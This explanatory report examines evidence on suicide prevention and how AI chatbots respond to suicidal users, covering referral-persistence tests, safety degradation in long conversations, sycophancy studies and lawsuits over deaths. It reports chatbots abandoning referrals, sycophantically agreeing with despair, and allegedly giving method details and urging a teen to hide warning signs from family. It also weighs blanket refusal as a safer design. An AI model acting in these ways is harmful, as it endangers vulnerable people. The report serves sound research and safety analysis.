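People can also make each other's situation worse. Children bullied by their peers have about 2.2 times the odds of suicidal thoughts and 2.6 times the odds of an attempt, according to *Relationship Between Peer Victimization, Cyberbullying, and Suicide in Children and Adolescents* (van Geel, Vedder and Tanilon, 2014). Bullies often pick on children who are already unhappy, so these figures overstate the effect of bullying itself. This is somewhat less of a problem in the evidence on loneliness. *Loneliness as a Predictor of Suicidal Ideation and Behaviour* (McClelland, Evans and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies that measured loneliness first and suicidal thoughts and behaviour later, and found that loneliness predicted both, partly through depression.

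Friendly conversations can do harm too. *Prospective Associations of Co-Rumination With Friendship and Emotional Adjustment* (Rose, Carlson and Waller, 2007) followed 813 schoolchildren for six months. Co-rumination means repeatedly discussing the same problems with a friend and dwelling on how bad they feel. Girls who did this a lot became closer to their friends, but also more depressed and anxious. Boys who did it became closer to their friends without becoming more depressed or anxious. The study did not measure suicidal thoughts. Still, it shows that a person can value a conversation, keep returning to it and get worse, so users' satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a helper is doing them good.

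Studies of online groups have found both kinds of result. For *Where Do Youth Learn About Suicides on the Internet, and What Influence Does This Have on Suicidal Ideation?*, Dunlop, More and Romer (2011) surveyed 719 Americans aged 14 to 24 twice, a year apart. Suicidal thoughts increased among those who had come across suicide in discussion forums, but not among those who had come across it on social networks. Young people whose mood was already sinking may have looked for such forums, as the patient in the chatrooms probably did. In *The Language of Social Support in Social Media and Its Effect on Suicidal Ideation Risk*, De Choudhury and Kıcıman (2017) compared similar users of mental health forums on Reddit who had received different comments. Users were less likely to post in a suicide forum later if the comments had expressed appreciation or a sense of belonging. The content of members'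 messages to each other seems to matter more than whether the group discusses suicide.

Direct encouragement of suicide is too rare and too hidden for anyone to have measured its effect, so the clearest evidence comes from single cases. In 2017 a Massachusetts judge convicted a young woman of involuntary manslaughter because, at 17, she had told her boyfriend over the phone to resume a suicide attempt he had broken off. He had thought about suicide long before that call and already knew of a method. But he had stopped, which suggests he was still ambivalent, and she was the only person he was talking to. A person trying to help would have kept him talking and sent someone to him.

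### Stories of people who coped

In Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute*, Papageno plans to kill himself until three boys remind him of another way to get what he wants. In *Role of Media Reports in Completed and Prevented Suicide* (2010), Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues studied 497 Austrian press reports and found that suicides tended to fall after reports about people who had thought of suicide but found a way to cope. They called this the Papageno effect. Newspapers published few of these reports, and not at random, so the study could only suggest that such stories protect readers.

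Experiments have since supported it. In *Effects of Media Stories of Hope and Recovery on Suicidal Ideation and Help-Seeking Attitudes and Intentions* (2022), Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues pooled randomised trials in which some people read or watched a story of recovery and others saw something unrelated. Among people with some vulnerability to suicide, the story reduced suicidal thoughts by about a fifth of a standard deviation, about the same as the effect Homan and colleagues found for brief treatments after an attempt (0.20). But the story trials usually measured thoughts very soon afterwards, whereas the brief treatments still had that effect after an average of five months.

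The only good evidence on deaths comes from a song the American rapper Logic released in 2017, in which a man who wants to die calls a crisis line and finds reasons to live. Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues (2021) examined the 34 days when the song drew the most attention. The crisis line received 9,915 more calls than expected, and there were 245 fewer suicides, a fall of 5.5%. The researchers could not tell whether the people who called were the ones who would otherwise have died, and something else may have lowered the number of suicides. Still, the fall is large for something that required no public money and restricted no method.

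### Which parts need a person?

Some of what helped in these studies consists mainly of words, such as asking directly about suicide, exploring reasons for living and telling a story of recovery. These do not obviously depend on who does them, although nearly all the evidence comes from human helpers or authors. A person can also use a form or an app to write down warning signs and ways to cope. Of the 36 trials in Homan and colleagues' review, only one used digital technology, and all included at least one follow-up contact with a professional, so there is little evidence on what such a plan achieves without follow-up.

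Other parts need someone who can be there in person. A relative can take a gun away, sit with the person through the night or drive them to hospital. A friend who gets no answer can go to the person's home. Saltz and Leibowicz also describe the "warm handoff", in which one helper brings the person directly to the next, and cite research in which this worked better than an electronic referral for adolescents with depression or anxiety. A safety plan also lists people to contact, and someone on that list has to be willing to answer.

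Caring letters are the hardest to classify because they are short, ask for no reply and could be automated by anyone. In the study of veterans, it made no difference to attempts whether a clinician or another veteran signed them. But *Text2whaiora after a suicide attempt* says the essential element of such a message is conveying that the sender is aware of the patient and has warm feelings towards them. If that is why the letters work, they depend on the reader's belief that somebody would notice their death. *Exploring the Impact of the Caring Contacts Intervention* is the plan for a trial with 510 veterans and service members. The trial aims to measure whether the messages work by making people feel that they matter and are connected to others, but it will not compare messages from a person with the same messages from a machine.

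## What do chatbots do over a whole conversation?

A counsellor who gives someone a crisis number can ask whether they will call it and, if not, why. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, tested how chatbots respond to such a refusal. All 17 chatbots recommended outside help when a user disclosed suicidal thoughts. When the user declined, some went on recommending it ten times in a row, while others dropped it at once.

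### When the user says no

In September 2026, Nepal and colleagues ran 150 conversations with each chatbot, 2,550 in total, using user messages they had written in advance. Each conversation opened with one of 15 disclosures that the team's clinicians had adapted from a standard scale for rating suicide risk. Five expressed a passive wish to be dead, five active thoughts of suicide, and five an intent to act.

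After the chatbot made a referral, the user rejected it, for example by saying they would rather keep talking to the chatbot. If the next reply still pointed to any person or service outside the conversation, even in passing, the user rejected that too, up to ten times. After the tenth rejection, or as soon as a reply contained no referral, the user asked to change the subject and chatted about medieval history.

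Every conversation contained a referral, and in 99.7% of them it came in the first reply. Nearly all the referrals named a particular service, which is roughly what California's SB 243 requires.

Another test published in October 2026 had a much worse result. In Scale AI's DistressBench, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recognised a user's distress but gave no referral in about 35% of conversations, according to *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026). The problem was worst in conversations with several exchanges. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes the same pattern.

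The most likely reason for the difference is that Nepal's simulated users said outright, in their first message, that they wished to be dead or were thinking of suicide. Real users may only hint at such thoughts, or take an hour to mention them. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that six major models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide in tests by the company Mpathic, but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation.

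After the first rejection, the chatbots in Nepal's study differed widely in how long they kept recommending outside help. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 of the ten rejections. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.01, stopping after the first rejection in nearly every conversation. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped that early at least half the time. Companies' flagship models were among both the most and the least persistent.

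The table shows eight of the chatbots. The first two columns of figures give shares of conversations, and the last two give shares of the replies that followed a rejection.

| Chatbot | Still referring after the tenth rejection | Referred again after the change of subject | Asked about the user's state or safety | Advised distance from anything the user could use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% | 99% | 2% | 4% |
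| Grok 4.7 | 91% | 82% | 11% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | 79% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26% | 83% | 97% | 65% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0% | 34% | 98% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 1% | 84% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 59% | 91% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 76% | 100% | 29% |

Claude Opus 5.5 ranks last on persistence alone, but that ranking slightly understates its performance. The count stopped at the first reply without a referral, so a chatbot that withheld the referral for one message to find out more scored the same as one that stopped giving referrals for good. Opus 5.5 asked about the user's state every time, and in three quarters of conversations it brought up outside help again after the user had changed the subject. DeepSeek V4 Pro also stopped early but almost never returned to the referral.

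Suppose the man whose marriage had ended told two of these chatbots that he did not want to call his sister. Gemini 3.7 Flash would probably tell him again to call someone, and would rarely ask how he was. Claude Opus 5.5 would ask how he was, and might not suggest calling anyone again until he had changed the subject. Neither would be likely to ask why he did not want to call her.

That last gap appeared in nearly all the chatbots. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek outside help, 173 (2.0%) asked what stood in the way. The five most persistent chatbots wrote about three quarters of the 8,818, because they spent longest in this part of the conversation, so the 2.0% mostly describes them. But the best of the others, GLM 5.3, asked in only 12% of its replies. The scripted user had raised objections the chatbots could have asked about, saying in one rejection that nobody would ever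 understand and in another that talking to someone else would not fix anything. Gatekeeper training teaches people to address objections like these.

The level of danger the user was in affected chatbots' persistence less than one would hope. Chatbots kept up the referral for an average of 1.26 more rejections when the user had stated an intent to act than when the user had expressed a passive wish to be dead. The level of danger made more difference after the change of subject, when chatbots returned to the referral in 68% of conversations that had begun with a stated intent, compared with 40% of those that had begun with a passive wish.

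Nepal and colleagues tested two consecutive versions of five chatbots, and in all five the newer version persisted less. In OpenAI's two pairs, persistence fell by about half. The other three changes were small, since both Claude pairs were already near zero and Gemini Flash stayed near the maximum. Some newer versions did better on other measures. Claude Opus 5.5 returned to the referral after the change of subject more often than Opus 5 did, and both newer Claude models advised people to put distance between themselves and a method more often than their predecessors did. The study shows that a company can't assume a new version will behave like the old one, but it doesn't show that newer chatbots handle these conversations worse overall.

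Chatbots that dropped the referral sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support (a rank correlation of −0.80, where −1 would be a perfect inverse order). In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 gave the user several crisis lines, and the user said they would rather keep talking to it. It replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere," and asked whether the user was safe. The reply did not suggest anyone else to contact, although the user had just turned down the crisis lines. A friend might say the same thing while waiting with someone for an ambulance, but then other help would already be coming.

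This finding is less certain than the counts of referrals. A language model coded the replies, and when three other models coded a sample of 200, the results differed on how often a chatbot had presented itself as the user's support. The original model found this in 35% of replies, while one of the others found it in 15% and also ranked the chatbots rather differently.

Nepal and colleagues tested all the models through developer access with no added instructions, so the companies' apps may behave differently. The simulated user also had no age or history, and it never softened or explained its refusals. Real people do soften and explain themselves, and a chatbot might respond better to a reason than to repeated flat refusals.

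### Do chatbots mention access to a method?

The last column of the table is the most relevant to means restriction. It shows the share of replies that told the user to move away from, lock up or hand over anything they could use to harm themselves. OpenAI's five models did this in 65% to 97% of their replies after a rejection, Claude models in 2% to 29%, Gemini models in 4% to 6% and Grok 4.7 in none. The figures leave out the first reply of each conversation, so a chatbot that gave this advice only in its first reply would score low.

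OpenAI's high figures are surprising because the Model Spec's clauses on self-harm and mental health don't include this advice. The company must have used some other means to train its models to give it. Its two newest models gave the advice less often than the versions they replaced, but still did so in most replies.

Telling someone to put things out of reach is only one step of lethal means counselling, and the study can't show how often chatbots take the other steps. Its column for questions about safety also counts questions about what had happened or how the user felt, so a chatbot could score 100% without asking whether the user had a method within reach.

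The judge also noted some safety-plan steps, such as agreeing to wait until morning, but Nepal and colleagues did not publish those results. They cite a simulation study in which newer models asked about suicide more directly than older ones, though still inconsistently.

### How long should a chatbot keep asking?

Nepal and colleagues say nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. They think dropping the subject after one rejection is hard to justify. But the most persistent chatbot in their test rarely asked about the user's safety, so persistence doesn't guarantee good care.

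A chatbot should expect users in crisis to reject suggestions to seek help. Nepal and colleagues cite research in which only a minority of people who saw a crisis line while searching online about suicide went on to call it, and many patients skipped follow-up appointments after a suicidal crisis. People with more severe symptoms also tend to be the least willing to seek help, a pattern psychologists call help negation. If the crisis is partly causing this unwillingness, people may become more willing as it passes, so a chatbot that treats the first refusal as final gives up too early.

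However, repeating a referral can do harm. A person who fears that a counsellor will send the police has just as much reason to fear this the fifth time they see the number. They may close the app and be left with nobody talking to them. Programmes that encourage people to seek help have improved attitudes towards it but, on average, have not led more people to seek it, so there is little reason to expect that repeating a referral will help much.

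The answer probably also varies with the person. Someone who intends to act tonight needs to reach another person quickly, and it is worth annoying him to make that happen. Someone who has passively wished to be dead for years might do better in a conversation that leads slowly towards contacting one friend. Counting referrals doesn't distinguish a chatbot that repeats a hotline number from one that asks whether there is anyone he would find easier to call. Tests with simulated users also can't show whether a real person would go on to call someone, which is the result that would settle the question.

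### Why replies get worse

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT correctly points to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages over a long period it gives an answer that breaks the company's rules.

A model writes each reply by reading the conversation so far, and several things can go wrong as the conversation gets longer. A user's disclosure may be the whole conversation at first, but only three sentences out of thousands a week later. The model may then treat a new request as if the user had never made the disclosure.

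A chatbot's earlier replies also influence its later ones. Anthropic explains that a model reads the earlier dialogue as its own and tends to stay consistent with it, which makes it harder to change direction. In December 2025 the company published a test of this using real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm, which users had shared as feedback. Newer models had to take over partway through these conversations, some of which older Claude models had handled badly. The older Opus 4.1 gave appropriate replies in only 36% of cases, while the figure was 73% for Sonnet 4.5 and 91% for Claude Opus 4.5. So developers can train a model to recover from a bad start, though the newer models had the advantage of correcting a weaker model's mistakes rather than their own.

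Anthropic ran a similar test for sycophancy on a broader set of old conversations, and the models did much worse. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic had not picked out the bad conversations, so some may have needed no correction. The company also sees a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, and found that this could feel excessive to users. People in distress may want warmth from a chatbot more than anyone else, and may also be harmed most when it agrees with them.

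*TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) describes how a chatbot's agreement can build up over a conversation. The researchers had one language model play patients with depression, anxiety or suicidal thoughts and talk to three small chatbots built for mental health support. In the most common failure, the patient said he felt hopeless and the chatbot answered that this was understandable. Feeling heard, the patient disclosed something worse, and the chatbot called that understandable too. Each reply looked kind when read alone, but the chatbot never questioned the hopelessness or suggested anything to do about it, and by the 12th to 15th exchange the patient sounded more hopeless than at the start.

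Three mental health practitioners who read transcripts of this pattern all found it concerning. It resembles co-rumination between friends, which made girls feel closer to each other and more depressed. But the simulation can't show that the replies caused the despair, because the program that played the patient could escalate the patient's distress on its own, and the researchers used a method that searched for conversations that went wrong. They found 67 distinct ways for a conversation to fail, 19 of them of this kind, but these counts don't measure how often real conversations follow this pattern.

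A model's role can also change during a conversation, so a good first reply doesn't reliably predict good later ones. Nepal and colleagues cite research in which models took on more responsibility, and more of a professional's role, as long mental health conversations went on. The open model that Judd and colleagues tested did something close to the opposite, becoming less likely to invite the client to say more as signs of risk increased.

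Most published tests are too short to reach the conditions OpenAI described. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* (Becker's Behavioral Health) describes an audit of nine chatbots in 810 simulated conversations, none longer than ten turns. Nepal's longest test conversations had about 22 exchanges. A person who confides in a chatbot every night for three months may send thousands of messages.

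### What the companies' figures leave undefined

OpenAI's main remedy for lost context is "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT receives in rare cases. A separate model writes these notes to record facts relevant to a serious danger, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time.

In May 2026, OpenAI reported that its updates had improved safe responses by 50% in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm. In tests across several conversations, the improvement was 39% for GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. The company did not give the starting points, so readers can't tell how often the responses were safe. If the 50% is a relative gain, it could be a rise from 20% to 30% of responses or from 60% to 90%.

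OpenAI also did not publish its definition of a safe response. Its description suggests that the tests mainly checked whether the model accounted for how earlier messages changed the meaning of a later request. Doing so is a real improvement, and it addresses a weakness that single-question tests can't detect. But much of the improvement seems to be in withholding information when appropriate, so a model could score well and still support the person poorly through the rest of the conversation.

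The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some may contain mistakes. A wrong note about a novelist's research could make ChatGPT treat her as a patient for as long as OpenAI keeps the note.

Anthropic's tests of longer conversations check whether Claude asks clarifying questions, offers resources without being overbearing, and avoids both refusing too much and revealing too much. In December 2025, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 in 78% and Opus 4.1 in 56%. Because each score combines all these criteria, it doesn't show which ones a model failed. In the remaining 14% of scenarios, Opus 4.5 could have offered too many resources or given someone a dangerous detail.

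Anthropic has since replaced those models, and the newer Claude Fable 5.1 scored only 60%. Both the 86% and the 60% come from tests without the app's instructions. The published scores don't show whether Anthropic made the test harder in between or the newer model was worse at this, like the models that slipped in June.

### An outside test of 77 models

The largest independent evaluation comes from Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model versions released between May 2024 and July 2026. The 157 simulated users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and many were meant to be difficult cases. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make the users more lifelike. More than 30 clinical experts helped define the 14 behaviours that automated judges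 looked for.

Transluce found that recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and that they helped users connect with other people more often than older models did. The newest models reinforced delusions and mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

This can be reconciled with Nepal and colleagues' finding that newer versions stopped suggesting referrals sooner, because the two studies covered different periods and measured different things. Transluce compared models across two years, while Nepal and colleagues compared versions released within weeks or months of each other. Most of the newer versions came out after Transluce's tests had ended, so models could have improved a great deal since 2024 and then become slightly worse in September 2026. A model can also suggest a friend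 or a counsellor more readily than its predecessors did and still drop the suggestion when the user says no.

The remaining problems mostly arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models would still help with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that users were writing about themselves, and occasionally with farewell notes. Axios' *Study* (2026) adds that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appeared in the same reply, where a model might urge the user to seek support and then write the text anyway. This is progress, because older models were more likely to write it without expressing concern, but someone who judges replies by whether they include a crisis referral would mark these as safe.

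Transluce also found that, apart from showing banners with crisis resources, the companies' apps were not generally safer than developer access. Cantor and colleagues found the apps safer on the most dangerous single questions. Both results can be right, because an app can run a filter that catches forbidden information in a single reply. Such a filter would miss the slow agreement that Chandra and colleagues describe, which develops over many replies.

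The conversations averaged about 20 messages, half of them from the model. So Transluce's results, good and bad, also describe fairly short conversations.

### What happens to the people

Unlike simulated users, real users can get better or worse. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis, most of them to ChatGPT, and interviewed 16 clinicians and mental health advocates.

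The respondents' reasons for choosing a chatbot were mostly about other people. About a third had nobody available at the time, a third feared that people would judge them, and a quarter did not want to be a burden. Some were having problems with the person they would normally have turned to. One respondent's only support was a boyfriend, and she or he was in trouble with him. The interpersonal theory would predict some of these reasons, because people who feel like a burden have a reason to confide in something that can't be burdened.

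Afterwards, 60% took a step that Ajmani and colleagues count as positive. Twenty-two percent tried a coping technique that the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer, so nearly two in five reached another person. One respondent described the chatbot as a bridge until they could call their therapist in the morning. Another 16% went to sleep, which still has value if it got them through the night.

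None of the 53 respondents called a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One became frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and then went to bed. Gemini 3.7 Flash's approach could frustrate users in the same way, though this is only one person's account. More than half of the respondents had never tried a helpline, so the chatbots were recommending help that these people were unlikely to use.

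The experts suggested smaller steps, such as asking who in the person's life might be supportive or helping them practise what to say. Ajmani and colleagues call this building preparedness. It fits what Nepal and colleagues found missing, since a chatbot that asks why someone won't call might learn who they would be willing to contact.

The survey can't show that the chatbots caused any of these steps. It had no comparison group, and people upset enough to look for help late at night often find some the next day anyway. Ajmani and colleagues recruited through the website and newsletter of a mental health charity, which reaches people who already look for support. Of the respondents, 79% were satisfied with the chatbot, but people who had come to depend on one, or who had died, are unlikely to have answered. Only four respondents said they were actively suicidal when they turned to the chatbot,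 so the survey is mainly evidence about other kinds of crisis.

A chatbot could also make it easier for people to tell nobody else about their suicidal thoughts. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a woman who confided hers to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Without a chatbot, she might have told one of them or no one at all.

Surveys have not settled whether chatbots replace human help or lead people to it. Nepal and colleagues cite a study in which people's intentions to seek help from chatbots for suicidal thoughts were largely unconnected to their intentions to seek help from other people. Those who meant to use a chatbot should have been less willing to talk to anyone else if chatbots were replacing human help on a large scale, and more willing if chatbots were leading people to it. But the study measured intentions,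 which people don't always act on.

Dependence seems to be concentrated in a small group. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* reports on a survey of 1,340 people aged 13 to 24, in which 9% of those who used AI were heavy users who were growing more dependent on it. They were also more likely to have been bullied, put down by their parents or exposed to violence at home. In many cases these troubles probably came before the heavy use, and they may have turned to chatbots because they had little else. Even so, an average over all users could show no harm while this group got worse.

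Evidence on sycophancy is just as limited. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review of 119 papers on how chatbots might harm mental health. The reviewers listed 22 kinds of harm, but concluded that it remains unclear how often sycophancy occurs and how it affects users. Anthropic, OpenAI and Transluce can measure how often a model agrees with a simulated patient, but it is much harder to determine how much that agreement changes a real person's wish to live.

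### Chatbots built for mental health

The evidence is mixed on whether chatbots designed for mental health care do better than general ones. Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) describes a test of 29 chatbots, 24 of them intended for mental health care. The specialised ones fell short when a user showed suicidal behaviour. Three specialised chatbots tested by Chandra and colleagues gave crisis resources in response to 85% to 92% of direct messages about suicide, but all three missed suicidal thoughts that the patient only hinted at over several messages. Ash did much better in Stamatis and colleagues' tests, though most of that team works for Ash's maker. The specialised label is a poor guide to quality, because it covers both commercial products and small free models that anyone can download.

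Users can become attached to these chatbots too. Chandra and colleagues cite a study of Woebot and Wysa, two apps built for mental health support, in which 18 of 24 users said they had formed a bond with the chatbot.

In principle, purpose-built chatbots are easier to test on people, because a company can recruit patients, compare its program with ordinary care and then sell the same program. But Chandra and colleagues cite a review in which 77% of studies of mental health chatbots based on language models had gone no further than scripted tests. General chatbots reach far more people in crisis, but they are harder to study because a company can replace the model halfway through a trial. Among the models Nepal and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 5.5 came out two months after Opus 5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash came out less than three weeks after Gemini 3.7 Flash.

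## What do deaths linked to chatbots show about cause?

Trials of chatbots have been too small and too short to measure effects on suicide deaths, so the public argument about chatbots and suicide draws heavily on lawsuits. A lawsuit can reveal nearly everything a person and a chatbot wrote to each other before the person died, a record researchers seldom have. But the record can't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

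A chatbot could contribute to a death in several ways, and public discussion often fails to distinguish them. The table lists them separately for four people who used ChatGPT. Every entry is an allegation, and a dash means the point is not among the main ones.

| Alleged contribution | Adam Raine, 16 | Alice Carrier, 24 | Mathias Habib, 15 | Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method information | Gave technical details | – | – | – |
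| Encouragement | Treated his wish to die as reasonable | Validated her suicidal thoughts | Romanticised death | – |
| Discouraging contact with others | Asked him to hide a sign from his family | Criticised her partner and crisis lines | – | – |
| Hopelessness or delusion | Mirrored his despair | Agreed with her despair | Convinced him that life was suffering | Reinforced paranoid delusions |
| Failing to act on warning signs | Never stopped a conversation | Never sent her messages to a human reviewer | Did not end the conversation or alert anyone | – |

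Method information is a main allegation in only one of the four cases. These cases are not a representative sample, though, and the allegation also appears in other lawsuits against OpenAI.

### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine used ChatGPT from September 2024 until he died on 11 April 2025. His family's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that it gave him technical details about a method, treated his wish to die as reasonable and offered to help him write a farewell note. Ostrovsky reports that in his last month, Raine told ChatGPT he wanted to leave something in his room for his family to find, and ChatGPT asked him not to. That exchange may matter more than the technical details, because a parent who found what he left could have taken it away and stayed with him.

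OpenAI's software scanned his messages as he wrote them. According to the complaint, it flagged 377 for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April, but ChatGPT never ended a conversation. A single flag may be a false alarm, but 23 at the highest level from one 16-year-old should have prompted a person to review the account. The software also missed things, including the last photograph he sent, which it gave a risk score of zero.

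The complaint also emphasizes a count in which ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. This count proves little, since a chatbot may mention suicide every time it recommends a suicide crisis line.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the company told the court ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The company also said he had told ChatGPT that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that people had ignored his cries for help. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of ChatGPT, because its terms of use forbid asking for advice about self-harm. Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

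The terms of use may affect who is liable, but they don't change what the replies did to him. Any judgment about that has to consider his history of suicidal thoughts, which both sides accept. The family's complaint quotes him as saying that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. But most people who have suicidal thoughts never attempt suicide, so his long history doesn't show that he would have died that April anyway. ChatGPT could still have contributed to his acting on those thoughts.

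The 100 referrals are less reassuring when compared with the number of chats that contained self-harm language. In *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the complaint, the family's side says that by April he was having 300 chats a day with ChatGPT, and that 17% of them contained such language. That is about 50 a day, or more than 500 in the last 11 days of his life. If both sides' figures are roughly right, most of those chats can't have included a referral, even if every referral came in April. A boy who says that people have ignored him also needs someone to ask whom he told and what happened, not just to tell him again to talk to someone he trusts.

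### Did staying in the conversation contribute?

The Raine family claims that OpenAI made ChatGPT more dangerous in May 2024, when it replaced an instruction to refuse messages about self-harm with a rule against leaving the conversation. This is the strongest argument against the view that more engagement is safer. If ChatGPT had refused every such message, it could not have given Adam Raine details about methods, approved of his wish to die or become what he called his "primary lifeline". He might also have tried harder to reach someone else.

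Some clinicians have asked for something close to this. The complaint cites a September 2025 open letter in which a group of them recommended that ChatGPT respond immediately to any user who expresses suicidal thoughts. It would say that it is not human and cannot provide the support the person needs, then direct them to someone they trust or to a crisis line.

The lawyers also point to the timing. They say his use of ChatGPT rose from less than an hour a day in December 2024 to nearly four hours a day by March 2025, after OpenAI revised its rules again on 12 February. But he began using ChatGPT about four months after the May 2024 change, so there is no use under the old instruction to compare. The lawyers' figures for self-harm language skip from January to March, so they don't show whether the rise began before or after the February revision. And a boy who was getting worse for other reasons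 would probably have written more too.

OpenAI's defenders can reply that the failure was in how ChatGPT engaged. The rule against leaving the conversation came with a rule against encouraging or enabling self-harm, and most of what the family describes would have broken the second rule. The first rule did not require ChatGPT to supply details or to ask a boy to hide his plans from his parents.

OpenAI's test results, which the complaint cites for a different purpose, give this reply some support. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when OpenAI tested it with single questions, but only 73.5% over several exchanges. The longer test may also have used harder questions, so length may not explain the whole drop. Still, a model that gives out instructions late in a conversation is failing to refuse, and GPT-4o could have kept talking to Adam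 without giving them.

The reply is right about the rules, but it compares refusal with a kind of engagement that GPT-4o did not reliably provide. A company has to write rules for the model it has. If a model becomes more likely to give instructions or agree with despair as a conversation goes on, then talking with a suicidal teenager for four hours a day gives it many chances to fail, and a flat refusal might have been safer for Adam. It might also have been another rejection for someone who already felt ignored. His case is good evidence that keeping a person talking does not protect them if the replies are bad, but it doesn't show how he would have responded to a refusal.

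### Three other deaths

Alice Carrier, a web developer in Montreal, began using ChatGPT in 2023 to troubleshoot computers and games consoles, and died in 2025. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) describes the lawsuit her mother filed in June 2026. Alice asked ChatGPT about suicide methods and her suicidal thoughts, and at first it told her to contact a crisis line or emergency services. Later, the suit alleges, it criticised her partner, validated her suicidal thoughts and urged her to keep talking to it. When she disclosed an attempt, it suggested a crisis line again, but agreed with her when she said that crisis lines did not help.

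OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking. It said that the version of ChatGPT she had used was no longer available and that the company had continued to improve replies in such situations.

A chatbot could do everything the suit describes without giving any method information. The conversation seems to have gone wrong when Alice turned down the referral. At that point, the chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested rarely asked what the obstacle was. ChatGPT allegedly did worse by agreeing with Alice's objection. Asking what had happened on her earlier calls might have led to another source of help.

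Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group representing his family, describes him as healthy, with no history of mental health problems. It alleges that ChatGPT drew him into unsolicited discussions of philosophy, and that he came away believing that life meant suffering and death would free him. According to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), the suit traces the change to a remark he made about a book on the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius. In late March he asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself. The suit alleges that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services, and later helped him make a practical preparation for after his death.

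If this account is accurate, ChatGPT helped to create his hopelessness, and a rule about refusing requests for methods would not have prevented that. But this kind of contribution is the hardest to establish. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026), his father said that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions, as one would expect in any long conversation about Greek ethics. A clean medical history is also weak evidence that he wasn't already at risk. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* cites a review in which about half of the people who died by suicide had denied any intent in the week or month before. A teenager who was already losing hope might have looked for such ideas himself, and the full transcript should show who raised them first.

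In February 2026, OpenAI said of these lawsuits in general that early filings often leave out many of the circumstances, and it asked people to reserve judgement. In the Carrier case, it answered that the product had since changed. That answer will be harder to give in Mathias's case, because he died six months after the company expanded its rule on self-harm.

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid delusions. In a lawsuit, his estate blames ChatGPT's design and alleges that OpenAI failed to warn of the risks, according to Daily Journal (2026). Software that looks for talk of suicide could miss this kind of danger until very late, because a person can be deluded for months without mentioning suicide.

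Axios also mentions a 29-year-old woman who asked ChatGPT for help with a farewell note. ChatGPT did not encourage her to die. The only failure in her case was that no other person knew she was in danger. ChatGPT did not alert anyone, which a human therapist would have had to do.

### Why cases can't settle cause

Each side chooses what to make public. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the Raine complaint used "selective portions" of Adam's chats, and says it gave the court the transcripts under seal. Some published excerpts do have gaps. As Ostrovsky quotes it, the reply in which ChatGPT asked Adam not to leave something for his family to find is missing words in the middle. But OpenAI's count of 100 referrals is also selective, because it leaves out whatever else those replies contained.

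The cases are an even more selective group. After a death, a family may search the person's phone and find months of conversation that nobody knew about. Someone who gets through a bad night with the help of a conversation usually tells no one. Lawsuits would therefore look much the same whether helpful conversations are rare or common.

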